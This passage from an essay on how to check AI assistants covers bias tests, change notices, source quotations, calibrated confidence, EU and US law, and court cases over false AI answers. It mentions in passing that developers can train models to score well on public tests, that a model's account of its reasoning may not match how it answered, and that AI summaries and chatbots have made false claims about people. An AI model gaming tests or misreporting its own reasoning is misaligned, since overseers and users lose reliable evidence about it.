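Some developers publish their own tests of political even-handedness. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, in which one of its models graded the answers for signs of bias such as covering only one side. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed political bias. Most questions aren't political, so the rate among political answers is higher. If 1% of answers concern politics, for example, 0.01% of all answers is 1% of the political ones.

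A month later, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposing political viewpoints, and a Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 and 89% for GPT-5. Anthropic released the prompts and the grading method, so anyone can repeat the test.

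Anthropic's own model didn't come first, which is mildly reassuring. But each company chose its own questions and used its own model as the main grader, and no independent body has to verify the results. The companies have since replaced the models they tested, and a developer can train a new model to do well on a public test. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an assistant is accurate, because the assistant could argue equally well for a true claim and a false one.

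### Notice of changes

Publicly disclosing changes to assistants would help guard against slants that owners introduce secretly or by accident. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI publishes Grok's. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, but not ChatGPT's full system prompt. Outsiders can't confirm that a published prompt is the one in use. They also can't tell from a prompt what a company changed in training or retrieval, and they still can't fully explain why ChatGPT began citing Reddit so much less.

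A more useful notice would give the date of each significant change to the model, instructions, retrieval or advertising, and name the subjects it is likely to affect. The woman's 60 correct answers and an auditor's error rate both describe the assistant as it was when they were collected, and people would know from the notice when they need new evidence. Inspectors with access to the company's systems could check that the notices were complete. Without such access, auditors could at least look for sudden changes in answers on days when the company had announced nothing.

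Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details of retrieval private, because anyone who knows exactly how an assistant picks its sources can exploit it. They could give those details to auditors in confidence. But a company could abuse this exception to disclosure, or describe every change as a general improvement in quality.

Notices would probably help auditors more than users, since labels did not significantly change what people chose in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. An archive of advertisements could show that a painkiller's maker had advertised in ChatGPT, but someone would still have to test whether its answers about painkillers had changed.

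### Links that a reader can follow

Links help a reader find claims that an assistant's sources don't support, but they can also make a false claim look better founded than it is. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher together with the German word for a scam got an AI summary that described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to the regional court's judgment in the case, LG München I (2026), the source listed first was a law firm's warning about a different company and didn't mention the publisher.

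Readers could catch some errors by opening the links an assistant provides, but few do. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that assistants show the exact passage behind a claim, with the passage's date. They also recommend that assistants separate evidence from inference, display conflicting sources and decline to answer when the evidence is weak.

This could make checking worthwhile again. Even if an assistant is so accurate that a two-minute search isn't worth the time, reading a passage below the answer for 15 seconds may be.

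The evidence that people would use the passages well is mixed. Kasneci and Kasneci cite studies in which explanations didn't consistently stop people from relying too much on AI. Marchal and colleagues warn that the mere presence of an explanation can create misplaced confidence, and that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. A quotation is safer than such an account because a reader can compare it with the original page. Provenance records can also prove that the page came from a health service, but not that its advice is correct.

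### Confidence that someone has tested

An assistant that gave honest probabilities would help users decide which answers to check. Developers can encourage this with a scoring rule that rewards honesty. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the assistant states 70%, its expected score is

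0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Suppose an assistant makes a claim that has a 70% chance of being true, and is graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it states and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. Its expected score is 0.30 if it claims certainty, 0.25 if it says 50%, and 0.21 if it says 70%, so it scores best by stating the true probability.

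Weather forecasters have long tested their probabilities against what actually happened, and AI researchers run similar tests on benchmarks. But few everyday answers from assistants come with a tested probability. Marchal and colleagues want developers to train models to describe their uncertainty accurately as well as to answer correctly.

An assistant can be well calibrated on average and still mislead users. Suppose it answers 770 questions about common drugs and 230 about rare ones, stating 90% confidence each time. If it is right on 99% of the common drugs and 60% of the rare ones, about 900 of its 1,000 answers are correct, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But someone who asks about a rare drug would have far too much confidence in the answer. Auditors should therefore test stated confidence separately for each subject and, where they can, for common and rare questions.

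### Sources with different errors

Using sources that make different mistakes protects people against errors that several assistants share. Marchal and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of epistemic models" in which people use clear labels and independent tests to choose a model by how it handles knowledge. This might weaken any single owner's influence, but it would do less about shared mistakes if the models had learned from the same texts, because many models could then amount to only about one or two independent sources.

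A pharmacist is a better check only if she has other evidence. If she asks the same assistant, the woman hears the same opinion twice. Pharmacies could prevent this by keeping a reference work that specialists maintain from the original trials. A clinic could ask its staff to write down their own view before they see an assistant's answer, so that any disagreement shows. This takes time, and staff who had come to trust the assistant might write very little.

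Mixing AI models has brought inconsistent gains. Researchers have not properly measured how much a human expert adds to an assistant on everyday questions. The expert's contribution probably depends on how often they already rely on AI.

### Support for reporting and reference works

None of these checks will work for long if nobody produces the evidence that assistants and auditors use. AI companies already pay some publishers for their articles. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp, its parent company, could receive more than $250 million over five years from a deal with OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies faster and more convenient access to Wikipedia articles.

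These deals mostly benefit organisations large enough to negotiate. They can also create a conflict of interest, since a newspaper that depends on income from an assistant's owner has a reason not to investigate that assistant. Governments could instead collect a levy from AI companies and let an independent body distribute it, with part of the money reserved for local reporting and for reference works on obscure subjects. But politicians might then try to influence who gets the money.

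Knowledge sanctuaries would preserve reliable material and give auditors something to compare answers with. They would need continuing funding for revisions, because a preserved drug guide could still contain outdated advice. There is little evidence about which kind of payment would keep people investigating and writing.

### Keeping any one assistant optional

If institutions make people use a particular assistant, its owner has less reason to keep it accurate. US regulators struggled to replace credit ratings in their rules, so it would be easier to keep particular assistants out of rules from the start than to remove them later.

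A health regulator could require clinics to check for drug interactions without telling them which product to use. Clinics could then use an assistant, a conventional database or a pharmacist, as long as the method met a published standard of accuracy. Schools and public offices could keep a way to get information without an assistant, and avoid contracts that make it hard to switch.

Reliance on an assistant can become compulsory even if no rule requires it. An employer may pay for only one assistant, or an insurer may ask a doctor to justify every departure from an assistant's advice, which would give her a reason to follow it even when she suspects a mistake. The case for preventing such pressure rests mostly on the history of credit ratings, but keeping reliance optional is easy while few institutions depend on a single assistant.

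### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These summaries list the main web domains a developer scraped, which could help researchers identify sources that models share. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice counts large-scale harmful manipulation among those risks. But the Act sets no maximum error rate for answers to everyday questions.

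Assistants may also fall under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks from the service, including risks to health, elections and fundamental rights. It must also arrange independent audits, publish an archive of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data.

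These audits fall short of the ones described above. The company chooses and pays its own auditor, although the Act bans fees that depend on the result and limits the other work the auditor can do for it. And the auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, not how often its assistant's answers are wrong.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on the search function's 159.1 million EU users, and that the chat doesn't always search the web. They think the chat is arguably a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question is unsettled. If ChatGPT answered the woman from what it had learned in training, the new duties might not apply to that answer.

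Researchers are already using the data-access rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for false answers. In the Munich case, LG München I ruled on 28 May 2026 that the summary was Google's own statement and banned Google from repeating most of the claims about the publisher and a related company. Google had argued that users knew they had to check AI answers against the links. The court replied that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't normally release anyone from liability for it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The order is interim, and Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google will appeal.

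Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition case. It held that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial statements, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The rulings don't directly conflict, because they involved different areas of law, but German courts haven't settled on one approach.

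American law is also unsettled. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case, partly because ChatGPT had warned the user that it could be wrong. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit over false accusations by Bard, Gemini's predecessor, without deciding whether Google was liable. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck also accuses Google of deliberately building in bias against him, an allegation he got from the chatbot itself. The judge declined to rule out that allegation before seeing evidence. A chatbot's account of its own programming may be as unreliable as its other answers, and an audit would be a much better way to test for bias.

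All these claimants had a business or reputation to protect, and most were complaining about what an assistant had told other people. The woman would instead be suing over advice she had followed. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages to a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds, but the airline was answering questions about its own fares. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper's wrong health advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, even though a reader who followed it had injured her skin. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but courts will have to decide whether a wrong answer is a software defect or merely wrong information.

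Liability can't replace audits, because it also depends on someone noticing the harm. The publishers could find the false claims by searching for their own names, but a patient who has a bleed may never connect it with an answer she read weeks earlier.

### Deciding whether to act on an answer

| Failure | Safeguard | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and slants that users can't see | Independent audits on hidden questions | Strong for factory audits, untested for assistants |
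| Unannounced changes | Dated notices that inspectors can verify | Weak |
| Claims that the sources don't support | Exact passages with dates and conflicting sources | Mixed, and few people open links |
| Confident wrong answers | Stated confidence, tested by subject | Sound in theory, little tested in everyday use |
| Mistakes that assistants share | Sources with different errors, including people | Strong on shared errors, mixed on the remedy |
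| Loss of original reporting and reference work | Independent funding and payment for content | Good on lost visits, weak on the remedy |
| Compulsory reliance | Rules that specify a task instead of a product | Suggestive, from credit ratings |

Most of these safeguards don't yet exist in full. In the meantime, a user can follow a few rules:

- Consider what would happen if the answer were wrong. If the mistake would be cheap and obvious, try the answer. If it could cause serious harm or stay hidden, ask a qualified person or read an official source before acting.
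- Tell the assistant the facts that could change its answer, such as other medicines, illnesses and the country you live in, but don't reveal which answer you hope to hear.
- Open the source for the claim you intend to act on. Check that it contains the claim, that it applies to your case and that it is recent.
- Count agreement from another assistant as a little extra evidence. If the two disagree about something important, don't act on either answer until someone with other evidence has settled it.
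- If somebody could profit from your choice, ask for the alternatives and their drawbacks, then check the important ones with a source that has nothing to sell.
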